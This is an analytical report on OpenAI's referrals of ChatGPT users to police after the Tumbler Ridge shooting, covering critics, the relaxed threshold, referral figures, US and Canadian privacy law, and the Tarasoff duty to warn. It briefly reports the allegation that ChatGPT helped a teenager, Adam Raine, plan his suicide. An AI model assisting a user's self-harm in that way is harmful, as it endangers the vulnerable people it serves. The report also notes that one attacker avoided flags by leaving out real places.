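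Some referrals also help people even when the user might never have attacked anyone. In Palm Beach County, Florida, a ChatGPT user repeatedly described plans to harm a former girlfriend, and OpenAI contacted the FBI, TechSpot reports, citing a police affidavit. Local police identified the woman and found that the man had been sending her anonymous messages. He pleaded guilty after police charged him with stalking and making electronic threats, and a court sentenced him to eight years of probation. Waldvogel and De Vynck report in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* that police said the chats made his threats more credible.

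The percentages would also change over time. If would-be attackers learned that OpenAI was referring more people to police, some would write more carefully or use another service, as Van Rootselaar reportedly learned to leave out real places. People with nothing to hide would have less reason to change how they write. A looser rule could eventually catch a smaller share of attackers but about as many other people.

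### The reaction to the August 2025 post

People raised privacy objections before the shooting was linked to ChatGPT. When OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it might refer users to the police, the response online was mostly hostile. Al-Sibai collected many of the complaints in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* and added questions of her own.

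One question was about swatting, in which someone makes a false threat in another person's name so that armed police raid that person's home. A user could try this through ChatGPT. Al-Sibai also asked how OpenAI would work out where users were. If OpenAI isn't sure who is typing or where they live, it could send the police to the wrong house.

Other critics were more worried about confidentiality. Altman had recently argued that people talking to ChatGPT should have the kind of privacy they get with a therapist, lawyer or doctor. Stephen Hardwick, a public defender, pointed out that criminal defence lawyers often write about crimes, and that an AI system that reported what they typed could expose their clients. Their work could also cause false alarms, since it can involve describing a violent act in detail with no intention of committing one. A reviewer would probably recognise legal work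 from the surrounding conversation, but only after reading confidential material.

Charles McGuinness, an AI developer, was reminded of Edward Snowden's revelations about American technology companies' cooperation with government surveillance, and thought it "not paranoid" to suspect that OpenAI was already passing on interesting chats. He offered a precedent but no evidence. Others predicted only that public and government pressure would widen the policy. This has partly happened, as OpenAI relaxed its criteria six months later under pressure from Canadian ministers.

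Ari Cohn, lead counsel on technology policy at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, an American free-speech group, partly blamed the people suing OpenAI. He argued that lawsuits and press campaigns about unwell users had made this kind of policy predictable. The technology blog Techdirt similarly argued that reasonable demands for accountability over the death of Adam Raine had led OpenAI to announce that it would spy on users and report them. Raine, a teenager, killed himself after ChatGPT allegedly helped him plan his suicide.

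The timing supports this only partly. OpenAI described its referrals as an existing practice, so the lawsuits may have prompted the disclosure without causing the monitoring. The policy also excluded self-harm, so it would not have led OpenAI to report Raine to the police. But Cohn and Techdirt are right that a company facing lawsuits over the users it fails to stop has a reason to watch everyone more closely.

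### Objections since the shooting

After February 2026, the debate in Canada turned to whether the government should make AI companies report more users. Michael Geist, a University of Ottawa law professor who specialises in the internet and privacy, was among the first to object. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), he argued that if reporting standards are too low, police could investigate users over what they write in private. He added that the same rule would presumably spread to emails, text messages and stored documents, since technology companies carry nearly everything people write.

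In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, he said he saw no significant difference between monitoring a chatbot and having Google read people's email and report on it. One difference is that an email provider carries messages between people, whereas ChatGPT answers the user, and its answer may encourage them or give practical help. That gives OpenAI a better reason than Google has to monitor its users, although they may feel just as exposed.

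Geist thought OpenAI's approach sounded "quite reasonable" from what he had heard of it, and said the company should be judged on whether it had a sound process and followed it. He said this in February and early March, before the plaintiffs alleged that communications executives had overruled the investigators. If that allegation is true, OpenAI would fail his test too. He proposed that companies publish their standards for reporting users and yearly totals of what they disclose to the authorities.

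Other Canadian privacy specialists were wary of new laws for different reasons. Sharon Polsky, president of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, questioned how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state". Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, warned that a policy made in response to a horrific crime may not prevent the next one and may do harm. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, said that governments that can demand personal information will always find a reason to want it (Osman, 2026, *The push to regulate chatbots after Tumbler Ridge is raising privacy fears*).

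In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University in British Columbia, makes the most detailed case against a duty to report. He compares it with existing Canadian duties, such as those requiring doctors to report suspected child abuse and banks to report suspicious payments. He thinks an AI company is in a worse position than either, because it has to predict violence from fragments of language, with almost none of the personal history normally used in a threat assessment. He expects that companies under such a duty would report ambiguous cases to protect themselves and leave the police to sort them out.

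In the worked example, a company that pays a penalty for each missed case and nothing for a false alarm would prefer the looser rule, however many harmless people it catches. Geist (2026) noted that critics raised the same worry in 2021, when the Canadian government proposed requiring online platforms to monitor content and quickly report some of it to police. The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits already give OpenAI a similar incentive.

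The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a legal advocacy group in Calgary, argued in a May report that proposals to regulate AI after the shooting could bring Canadians' private chats under state surveillance (JCCF, 2026). In a 2026 article for the Epoch Times, its vice president, Luke Neilson, wrote that he expects Bill C-34 to lead chatbot companies to monitor more conversations and send doubtful cases to the police to be safe. The federal bill would fine companies up to 3% of their global revenue for breaking its rules. Neilson says it would require them to refer users who express an intention to harm themselves or others to a suitable crisis service. The bill does not define which services are suitable, and Neilson presumes that they could include the RCMP. Companies would also have to disclose any criteria they have for reporting dangerous users to the RCMP. His prediction depends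 on how companies interpret these duties when they face large fines.

Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, told 620 CKRM that a reporting requirement should be considered, but she did not want people to think OpenAI had overlooked something easy. She told Osman that any legal threshold would have to be very narrow, because people confide in chatbots much as they would in a diary or a friend. Michelle Rempel Garner, a Conservative member of parliament, has proposed a bill that would have a judge decide when someone's personal information should be accessed. Going to a judge would take too long if an attack were expected that night, but could suit a credible threat with no date, where a day's delay would matter less.

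In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a memo to two federal ministers, McGill University researchers Owen and Hayes (2026) warned that mandatory reporting would expose private conversations on a scale that "sits uneasily" with Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. They also accepted that OpenAI's worry about police turning up unannounced at a young person's door was "not entirely unreasonable". But they thought a regulator should set the conditions, rather than a company settling that question alone.

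One of the two, Taylor Owen, also pointed out to Osman that companies already monitor conversations without any law requiring it. In the worked example, software scans all 1 billion users and flags about 100,000 under either rule. The looser rule changes only how many of the flagged users OpenAI refers to the police, so someone who objects to the scanning itself has nearly as much reason to object to the strict rule.

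A company could avoid scanning conversations by building a chatbot whose conversations it can't read. Christakis describes a WhatsApp mode, which Meta launched in May 2026, that prevents the company from seeing users' conversations with its AI. This protects users from police referrals, data breaches and court orders, but it also leaves the company unable to step in when someone is planning violence. If OpenAI refers many more people to the police, some users may move to services like this, including a few of those it most needs to notice.

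### What a mistaken referral can do

French authorities took a ChatGPT user in Strasbourg into custody and searched his home after the FBI detected his exchange with the chatbot and alerted them, according to Particle News. They found no weapon, and prosecutors dropped the case because he had only asked an AI questions. He had a history of psychiatric problems and was hospitalized involuntarily after his release. Christakis calls the episode an armed police call-out and discusses it as an example of companies referring users, but Particle News does not specify whether OpenAI reported him.

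It is hard to say whether this was a false alarm. The prosecutors decided there was no crime worth pursuing, but that doesn't rule out danger, and he may have needed treatment. Still, the police response was frightening and intrusive, and someone who was only exploring a dark idea would have gone through much the same thing.

Police visits can also turn violent. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), an article from a University of Minnesota law journal that supports a reporting law, acknowledges that officers can startle people and that the encounter can escalate into serious harm. Al-Sibai mentions a man whom police killed in 2025 during a mental health crisis linked to his use of AI, although nothing in her article suggests that OpenAI had reported him. His death shows that the danger is real, but to compare a strict rule with a looser one, we would need to know how often visits after a chatbot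 referral end badly, and nobody has published that figure.

Each visit may be riskier than police calls in general, because people in distress are among those most likely to type alarming things. Zajko told BetaKit that police lack the expertise to evaluate much of the content on services like ChatGPT, including messages from people with mental health problems.

There is even less evidence on bias. OpenAI has not published the age, ethnicity, language or health of the people it refers, so outsiders can't check whether it treats some groups more harshly. It might, because a reviewer could misread slang, song lyrics or someone writing in a second language, and might find the same violent sentence more worrying if the user had mentioned a psychiatric diagnosis. A diagnosis may be relevant to risk, but if reviewers give it too much weight, the police will be more likely to visit people who are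 open about their illness.

A last worry is that people will stop confiding in chatbots. A woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, wrote to Claude, the chatbot made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, that she would attack a sheriff's office, according to the arrest report cited in TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026). Anthropic reported the chat, and deputies arrested her at home, according to Constantin's *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (2026). A threat against a real place is a much better reason for a referral than a vague fantasy, but other people who use a chatbot as a diary may still decide to be careful what they write.

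Diab expects users to change what they say or stop talking if they believe anything they say could lead to a police report. The available evidence shows concern more than changed behaviour. Osman cites a Leger poll from August 2025 in which 83% of Canadians had privacy concerns about AI, and an earlier survey in which only 40% believed businesses respect their privacy rights. Neither survey measured whether people had stopped seeking help from a chatbot.

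If such an effect exists, it could touch more people than all the false alarms together, because it would reach users whom OpenAI never flags. If one user in 10,000 in the invented example stopped confiding in ChatGPT, that would be 100,000 people, twenty times the number of false alarms under the looser rule. The harm would depend on what they did instead. Some would talk to a friend or a doctor, which could be better for them, and others would talk to nobody.

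### Careful review and help without the police

Supporters of more reporting reply that better screening can prevent many of these harms. *Closing the Reporting Gap* proposes that experts check worrying content first, so that police are involved only when necessary. It also acknowledges that a reporting law might not settle cases like Tumbler Ridge, where the threat was not clearly credible and imminent.

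A second check could help a great deal if the reviewers had better information. Suppose OpenAI used the looser rule but sent its cases to a specialist team instead of the police. If the team passed on 95% of the attackers and only 10% of the false alarms, the police would hear about roughly 81 attackers and 500 other people. Strict review alone produced the same 500 false alarms but caught only 72 attackers.

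Diab discusses a version of this, in which companies would report to an independent safety commission staffed by threat-assessment professionals. He agrees that it could reduce over-reporting, but objects that the commission would still work from the same fragments of conversation. That is true if it sees only the chat log, but it could do better if it could also check for a gun licence or earlier police visits, or speak to the user's family. Another body would then be looking into the lives of thousands of people, nearly all of them harmless, so some of the loss of privacy would remain.

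OpenAI could also offer help without involving the police. In August 2025 it wrote that it was considering a feature that would let users choose in advance someone for ChatGPT to contact in severe cases, and a network of licensed therapists whom people could reach through ChatGPT. In February 2026 O'Leary promised that ChatGPT would direct users to local helplines when it knew their location. The base-rate problem matters much less for these steps, because showing a helpline number to 100,000 people who don't need it does little harm, while sending officers to all their homes could do a lot.

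A determined attacker can ignore milder steps. Van Rootselaar went ahead with the attack even though, by OpenAI's count, ChatGPT had recommended professional help hundreds of times. A user's chosen contact might also stay silent, as Bryant allegedly did.

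## The revised criterion and the referrals made under it

In February 2026, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had relaxed its threshold for referring users to police, a move in the direction its privacy critics feared. It announced the change under heavy political pressure, but had apparently made at least part of it before the shooting. Between July and September, it made more than 200 referrals.

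### The ministers' criticism

After the ministers met with OpenAI in Ottawa on 24 February, Solomon said they had expressed their "disappointment" that the company brought no "substantial new safety measures", according to CFJC Today's *Federal officials express ‘disappointment’ after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting* (2026). OpenAI promised to return with concrete proposals. The next morning Solomon said, "Of course, a failure occurred here," The Logic, a Canadian business news site, reported. The ministers threatened to impose changes through two planned bills, on privacy and online harms, if OpenAI did not make them itself.

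Solomon had not read the June conversations, so he could not say whether reviewers had misjudged them. He told reporters that he did not know the details and was not asking OpenAI for them, because the police were still investigating.

He complained more broadly, saying that Canadians expected AI companies to escalate credible warning signs "in a timely and responsible way", according to Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). That standard leaves out imminence. Laidlaw, the cybersecurity law professor, argued that the police should investigate a real concern about people's safety "even if it's not imminent". She also warned that the police could not cope with a report of every suspicion.

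Eby wanted the federal government to set the threshold. He argued that a clear legal rule would protect companies as well as the public, since a company that followed it would have an answer to privacy complaints. He also wanted OpenAI to meet the families and explain its decision in person.

OpenAI's letter two days later did not satisfy him. *OpenAI pledges stronger safety protocols* (Osman, 2026) reports that he called the changes "cold comfort" and said AI companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds", especially when they face no apparent consequences for failing to meet them. Taylor Owen, who sits on the government's expert panel on online safety, objected to using the threat of a law to obtain voluntary promises. Their criticism would apply even if the revised criterion were good, because OpenAI could change it again.

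### What the letter changed

Under the revised criterion, OpenAI can refer a user who has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack if there may be a "potential risk of imminent violence". O'Leary added that OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered that account today.

Outsiders can learn more about the criterion from that claim than from the criterion's wording. Van Rootselaar attacked more than seven months after the ban, and the published evidence suggests she had not begun to prepare by June. If her account would now qualify, reviewers must be able to call a danger imminent without any sign that an attack is days away. That is closer to Justice Cory's reading of "imminent" than to the everyday one. Under that reading, the gun owner with a detailed plan and no date would probably qualify too.

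However, O'Leary made the claim sixteen days after the shooting, to ministers who were threatening legislation, and nobody outside the company could check it. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the account "with the benefit of our continued learnings". Those learnings may include the knowledge that the account's owner went on to kill eight people. A better test, which O'Leary did not describe, would be to mix the June conversations with those of other banned users and give them to reviewers who did not know how any of the cases ended.

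The letter also contained several smaller changes, some of which would have made no difference to this case.

| Change | Would it have mattered in Van Rootselaar's case? |
|---|---|
| Reviewers can refer a user who leaves out the target, means and timing | Yes, according to OpenAI |
| Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases | Possibly, since staff reportedly disagreed about hers |
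| Canadian police get a direct point of contact | No, because OpenAI chose not to contact them |
| ChatGPT directs users to local helplines | Probably not, since it had recommended professional help hundreds of times |
| OpenAI gets better at spotting banned users who return | Possibly, because it missed her second account |
| OpenAI periodically checks the thresholds for its automated flags | Not for the first account, which the software did flag |

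OpenAI may have been undermining its own efforts to spot returning users by telling banned users how to come back. The lawsuits filed in April 2026 allege that when OpenAI closes an account for dangerous behaviour, it tells the user how to return after a 30-day suspension, or how to open a new account immediately with a different email address. OpenAI's response to the suits, as quoted in an Agence France-Presse story in the Jamaica Observer, does not address this allegation. Harrison Dupré, in *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post*, also writes that OpenAI's customer service has encouraged banned users to open new accounts.

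### A change from before the shooting

OpenAI's work on refining its criteria must have started before the killings. O'Leary wrote that the company had brought in mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts "several months ago" to help, and the attack had taken place only sixteen days before her letter. She did not say when OpenAI relaxed the criterion, but she wrote that it had changed its referral process "over the past several months", so at least some of the changes were probably in force by 10 February.

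This is partly to OpenAI's credit, since it suggests that the company had noticed a weakness and begun to fix it before any minister complained. But it also means that, for some time before the attack, OpenAI may have held a record of conversations that its new criteria would have led it to refer. Because the account was closed, no new activity on it could prompt another review, so someone would have had to go back through the old cases.

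O'Leary did not mention any such recheck of users already banned for violence. OpenAI could probably have done one, because it still had the conversations and has since counted ChatGPT's refusals across both of Van Rootselaar's accounts. If OpenAI had relaxed the criterion by November 2025 and then rechecked those users, the RCMP could have received a referral at about the time Van Rootselaar and Bryant allegedly began discussing preparations, and before the seized guns came back to the house, if her relative is right about the date. This assumes the criterion was already as flexible in November as the one O'Leary described in February, which is uncertain.

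An imminence standard gives a company little reason to review old cases. A conversation from June can hardly show in November that an attack is about to happen, so staff may have assumed that old cases no longer posed a risk. That assumption is wrong for someone whose plans develop over months, but OpenAI could not have discovered this by rereading the chats, whereas the police could have by visiting the person.

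The plaintiffs' lawyers alleged in April that OpenAI did not report Van Rootselaar in June 2025 "because reporting one case would mean reporting thousands". If OpenAI had that fear, it would have even more reason not to recheck old cases, since a recheck would bring them all up at once.

### Whether OpenAI has rechecked old cases

The Canadian government asked for a recheck after the shooting. Solomon spoke to Altman by video on 4 March and said afterwards that Altman had agreed to apply the new standards to cases OpenAI had already flagged and to report any that now qualified to the RCMP. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, a company spokesperson confirmed the call and described its subject in general terms, but did not specifically confirm this promise.

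OpenAI does not appear to have published any result of the recheck, so it is unclear whether it took place, how far back it went and whether the police learned of anyone because of it. The promise also seems to have covered only cases for the RCMP. If so, it would not have applied to a user in Brazil or Ohio whom OpenAI banned in 2025 under the stricter criteria.

Solomon said Altman had agreed to provide a report on the systems OpenAI was developing to identify "high-risk offenders and repeat policy violators", and to look at how Canadian experts could help review high-risk cases involving Canadian users. By 10 April the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a federal body, had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report, according to *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (Karadeglija, 2026). If those protocols include the structured criteria,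 someone outside the company can now read them.

### The apology and the April post

Altman apologised to Tumbler Ridge on 24 April. He said he was sorry "that we did not alert law enforcement" to the account, and acknowledged the "harm and irreversible loss" the community had suffered, as DW reported. He was apologising for a specific decision, but he did not concede that anyone had broken the rules in force in June 2025. His apology is consistent with O'Leary's letter, according to which the account did not meet the old criteria but would meet the new ones.

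Four days later OpenAI published the post on community safety that describes how a flagged conversation can reach the police. The company repeated that a user need not spell out the target, means and timing. It also used firmer language about referrals. In August 2025 it had written that it "may" refer a case that met its threshold, but in April it wrote that "we notify law enforcement". If OpenAI means this literally, its leaders must now report every case they judge to meet the threshold, though they can still decide that a case does not meet it.

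Harrison Dupré found the post bizarre because OpenAI did not mention Tumbler Ridge or any other real attack linked to ChatGPT. Reporters were already asking the company about seven lawsuits over the shooting, and those lawsuits became public the day after the post. OpenAI also described its criteria as flexible without saying that they had once been stricter, so readers who had not seen O'Leary's letter could not have known that the criteria had changed.

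OpenAI later described "safety summaries" that let ChatGPT take an earlier warning sign into account in a new chat. The company keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. Their stated purpose is to make ChatGPT's answers more careful, but they could also help with referrals if reviewers can see them.

### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI gave its first referral figure on 30 October, in a post that its *Safety* news page lists as *Community safety report and new protections for teens*. The company said it had made over 200 referrals in the third quarter and that they were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots".

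Much of the post was about what ChatGPT will and won't answer. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will stop reconstructing past mass attacks for users of any age. It will also withhold practical information about weapons and security systems from teenagers, even if they show no sign of violent intent. Because these limits cover whole groups of users, OpenAI doesn't have to predict which of them are dangerous, but the limits don't alert anyone who could help.

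Two hundred referrals in a quarter is a little over two a day. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If each referral concerned a different person, the company referred roughly one user in 4.5 million. Referrals were still much more common than emergency requests from the authorities, of which OpenAI received about 14 a quarter in the first half of the year.

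The figure also bears on the allegation that OpenAI's leaders thought reporting Van Rootselaar would mean reporting thousands of similar users. At 200 referrals a quarter, OpenAI would take two and a half years to make 2,000. If its leaders did reason that way in June 2025, they may have greatly overestimated the number of similar cases. Or OpenAI may be applying the revised criterion more narrowly than O'Leary implied, so that many users like Van Rootselaar still go unreported.

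Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much relaxing the criteria contributed to the 200 referrals, because the company gave no figure for any earlier period. Even a figure for the same quarter of 2025 would not settle this, since ChatGPT's user numbers and OpenAI's detection software may also have changed. The most useful number would be how many of the 200 cases the old criteria would have excluded, which OpenAI could work out from its own files.

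The lack of a breakdown by country is a particular problem for Canada. Its ministers asked for a direct line to the Canadian police, but they can't tell from the published total how often OpenAI has used it, if at all.

OpenAI has not substantiated its claim about disrupting violent plots, because it has not provided data on outcomes. Rijo notes that it did not disclose how many referrals led to arrests or charges, or how many concerned threats against specific people. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) adds that the company gave no count of banned accounts. Arrests alone would be a poor measure, because police may jail a harmless person after a bad referral, and a good one may lead only to a family locking up its guns. A more informative measure would be how often the police still thought the danger was real after they had checked. OpenAI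 would have to get that information from the police, who may not always be willing or able to share it.

Some of this may appear in the first Community Safety Report, along with anonymised examples of how violence-related harm shows up on OpenAI's services. But OpenAI has committed to sharing "meaningful findings", which, as Rijo points out, lets the company decide what is meaningful.

### The Brazilian farmer

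OpenAI linked to two news reports to support its claim that referrals were working. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida, apparently the one against the Palm Beach County man who threatened his former girlfriend and later pleaded guilty. The other was about the Brazilian farmer, whose case is much less settled.

Rijo summarises that report, which the Kyrgyz news site open.kg based on the BBC's coverage. The 36-year-old farmer, who lives in Espírito Santo state, spent 54 days in custody over alleged plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He left custody on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son.

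His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, the objection is serious, because a reviewer or judge needs the replies to understand many of the messages. "Yes, do that" could be a man agreeing to a plan the chatbot had suggested, or telling it to carry on with a story. OpenAI has itself complained in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits that the plaintiffs quote conversations selectively. It also has an interest in leaving out replies that might embarrass it.

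A company could defend sending police only part of a conversation at first on the grounds that this limits how much private material it discloses before anyone has assessed the danger. The police can then formally request the rest. The defence is weaker once a man is in custody, because the court then needs any evidence that might clear him as well as the evidence against him.

OpenAI used the case to illustrate its work in the third quarter, but the referral seems to date from the second. Counting back 54 days from 13 August puts the start of his detention at about 20 June, and OpenAI must have made the referral before that. The referral was therefore probably not one of the 200.

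Neither example shows much about what the revised criterion has added. Both men allegedly talked about harming a particular person they knew, which gave OpenAI an identifiable target, so reviewers might well have referred them under the old criteria. Van Rootselaar's reported scenarios about a shopping mall were harder to judge, and OpenAI has not publicised a referral that closely resembles her case.

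The Brazilian case also shows why direct contact with the police might matter, since OpenAI's warning went through the FBI. That may have done no harm when the danger had been building for two months, but if someone is planning to kill that night, each extra office delays the warning when there is little time to act.

### Other AI companies

The revised criterion applies only to OpenAI. Laidlaw said in February that every AI company sets its own policy on when to inform the police. At the time of O'Leary's letter, Canadian ministers had not met Google, Meta or Anthropic to discuss their policies, although Solomon intended to, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. Anthropic reported the woman in Bonita Springs, but she had threatened a specific sheriff's office, so her case reveals little about how the company handles less specific dangers.

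The differences between companies could matter because users can switch to another chatbot. OpenAI says Van Rootselaar wrote that she would do this. If she did, any police warning about those conversations depended on another company's threshold. A national threshold like the one Eby proposed could cover all of the companies, while OpenAI can change only its own.

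## Whether the law allows or requires a company to tell the police

OpenAI could set its own referral threshold, and relax it later, because American and Canadian privacy law mostly leaves the choice to the company. The statutes allow a business to give the police someone's private information in some circumstances, but do not require it to do so for threats of violence. The lawsuits over the shooting raise the question of whether OpenAI had a duty to warn, a legal obligation to alert a potential victim or the authorities to a danger posed by someone else.

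### What American law allows

The US Stored Communications Act generally forbids companies that carry or store the public's electronic messages from disclosing them, but it makes an exception for emergencies. A company may give a government body the contents of messages if it believes in good faith that "any person" could be killed or seriously injured and that the disclosure cannot wait (FindLaw). A matching exception covers account records, such as a user's name (GPO, 2010).

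The Act's standard is close to OpenAI's threshold but looser. It depends on what the company honestly believes, so a company that reports a harmless user it sincerely mistook for a dangerous one has not broken the Act. "Any person" includes the user, so the Act does not require OpenAI's policy of not referring suicidal people to the police.

The Act also leaves out the word "imminent". Until 2006, the exception for account records used a similar term, "immediate danger". Congress replaced that version with one that requires the disclosure, rather than the danger, to be urgent, according to amendment notes on GovInfo, the US government's document service. The difference matters for the gun owner who has a detailed plan but no date. Because nobody knows when he will act, a company could reasonably believe that it should not wait even a day to report him. On a strict reading of "emergency",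 however, a danger that may be months away would not qualify.

Whether the exception covered reporting Van Rootselaar in June 2025 therefore depends on what OpenAI believed. If its leaders had agreed with the employees who reportedly saw an imminent risk, the exception would easily have covered a referral. If they thought the danger was real but distant, the case for using the exception would have been weaker but still arguable. In its February explanations, OpenAI cited its own threshold rather than any legal bar.

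The Act defines a "governmental entity" as an American federal, state or local agency, so the emergency exception, read literally, did not let OpenAI send the conversations straight to the RCMP. OpenAI could have sent them to the FBI to pass on, as happened with the Brazilian farmer. It could also have given the RCMP her account details directly, because the Act lets companies disclose such records to anyone who is not a governmental entity.

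Another exception covers messages that appear to concern a crime and that a company obtained "inadvertently". It fits a technician who happens to find one while repairing a server better than a company that deliberately scans conversations for violence.

The Act may not apply to ChatGPT. Congress passed it in 1986 for companies that carry or store other people's messages, whereas a ChatGPT user is writing to OpenAI's own product. Even if it does apply, the Act allows disclosure with the consent of a message's intended recipient, which could be OpenAI. Bot Mutiny reported that on 3 December 2026 Judge Corley found OpenAI had shown neither that the Act applies to ChatGPT nor that the company cannot consent to disclosure. She was deciding whether to seal court documents, so her finding doesn't settle either question. If other courts go further and hold that the Act does not apply, it will no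 longer limit OpenAI's referrals.

### What Canadian law allows

Canada's main privacy law for businesses is the *Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (2000), or PIPEDA. British Columbia has its own privacy law for businesses, but PIPEDA generally governs information that crosses borders. Parliament last amended PIPEDA in March 2025, so the current wording was already in force that June.

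Section 7(3) lists the cases in which a business may disclose personal information without the person's knowledge or consent. Paragraph (d) lets the business disclose information to a government institution on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a breach of the law that "has been, is being or is about to be committed". In an emergency that threatens someone's "life, health or security", paragraph (e) lets the business inform anyone who needs to know.

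| Rule | How sure must the company be? | How soon? | What harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's threshold, as stated in February 2026 | The risk is credible | Imminent | Serious physical harm to others |
| Stored Communications Act, emergency exception | It believes so in good faith | Disclosure cannot wait | Death or serious physical injury to anyone |
| PIPEDA, paragraph (d) | It has reasonable grounds to believe so | Past, present or "about to be committed" | Any breach of the law |
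| PIPEDA, paragraph (e) | The recipient needs the information | There is an emergency | A threat to anyone's life, health or security |

Paragraph (d) covers a broad range of harms, including suspected fraud, but it is fairly strict about how soon a future crime must be expected. None of the published material from June 2025 suggests that Van Rootselaar was about to attack. OpenAI might have had firmer grounds for reporting her if she had admitted to a past crime, such as getting an illegal gun.

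Paragraph (e) does not require a crime, but if the person is alive, the business must tell them in writing, "without delay", that it has disclosed their information. A company that used this exception to report a would-be attacker might have to let them know that the police were coming.

Neither paragraph clearly covers a credible danger with no date, and that gap is probably the best legal argument for an imminence threshold. A company that refers people on weaker evidence takes some risk of breaking PIPEDA. The risk seems small for a user who reportedly described shootings at a real mall over several days. A regulator seems very unlikely to pursue a company for warning the police about such a user, though it might well object to hundreds of referrals based on angry remarks.

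British Columbia's privacy commissioner may soon give a view. The commissioner is reportedly seeking the chat logs and OpenAI's records about its decision not to report, according to *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* (Lee, 2026), an article on what the December ruling means for Canadians.

### Tarasoff

The idea of a duty to warn comes largely from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976. In the summer of 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff.

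The psychologist thought Poddar should be in hospital and alerted the campus police, by phone and in writing. Officers detained him, found him rational and let him go after he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. Nobody warned her or her parents. Poddar killed her that October, about two months after revealing his plan.

Her parents sued the university, its therapists and its police. American law does not ordinarily require a person who knows that someone else is dangerous to do anything about it. Courts make an exception if the person has a special relationship with either the dangerous individual or the potential victim, and the California court held that treating a patient creates such a relationship. Once therapists determine that a patient poses a serious danger of violence, or should have determined it by the standards of their profession, they must take reasonable care to protect the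 foreseeable victim. That may mean warning the victim, calling the police or doing something else. The majority wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins," meaning that a patient's confidentiality gives way when other people are in danger.

A therapist's duty under *Tarasoff* depends on how serious the danger is and whether the therapist can foresee who will be hurt, not on whether the danger is imminent. Poddar could not carry out his threat until Tarasoff returned, and the court did not treat that delay as an excuse. Timing affects only what counts as reasonable care. A therapist would need to phone someone immediately about a threat for tonight, but would have time to try treatment if the threat were for the autumn. The Canadian court in *Smith v. Jones* did weigh imminence, but it was deciding whether a psychiatrist was allowed to speak, not whether he had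 to.

If courts applied the rule to OpenAI, the plaintiffs could use the words "should have determined" to argue that competent reviewers would have seen the danger. The company's sincere belief in June 2025 that it had seen no credible and imminent planning would not be a complete defence. Justice Mosk, one of the judges in *Tarasoff*, objected to this wording because he doubted that therapists had any reliable standard for predicting violence. He would have limited the duty to therapists who had actually concluded that the patient was dangerous.

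Other parts of California law help OpenAI. The campus police in *Tarasoff* also knew about the threat, but the court held that knowing was not enough to give them a duty to warn Tatiana Tarasoff, because they had no special relationship with her or with Poddar.

The victim must also be identifiable. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a boy who had said he would kill a young child in his neighbourhood, and he did so within a day. The same court held that the county had no duty to warn the parents nearby, the police or the boy's mother, because he had not threatened a particular child. Shoppers at a mall would be at least as hard to identify as the children of one neighbourhood. If Mother Jones is right about the June conversations, *Thompson* may be a bigger obstacle for the plaintiffs than the missing date.

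California put the therapists' duty into a statute in 1985. Therapists can now satisfy it by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police, according to *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026). Lior counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that allow them to and four that have no rule.

### The case for a duty on AI companies

Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, argues that courts could extend a narrow version of this duty to AI companies. In her view, the principle behind *Tarasoff* is that someone with special knowledge of a danger, and some responsibility for the person who poses it, should protect those at risk. She thinks the principle can apply to new kinds of relationships, including the one between a chatbot company and its users.

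She thinks the duty would in one respect suit AI companies better than therapists. A therapist who warns a victim breaks a promise of confidentiality that is central to the job. Technology companies owe their users much less confidentiality, so a duty to disclose would conflict less with their other obligations.

A therapist's duty comes from the same close relationship that creates confidentiality. If OpenAI's relationship with its users is too loose to demand much secrecy, it may also be too loose to make the company responsible for them. OpenAI's own position has a similar difficulty, because Altman has argued that conversations with ChatGPT should have the kind of privacy that people get with a therapist, while the company denies having a therapist's obligations.

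Lior would limit the duty to conversations that automated systems flag. She calls Van Rootselaar's case "relatively straightforward" because the software had flagged the account and staff had read the conversations. A court would only have to decide whether OpenAI acted reasonably on what its staff saw, not whether it should have been watching. Lior also likes that this is an ordinary negligence question, because many suits against AI companies depend on whether a chatbot is a "product" with a "defect", which is a much less settled area of law.

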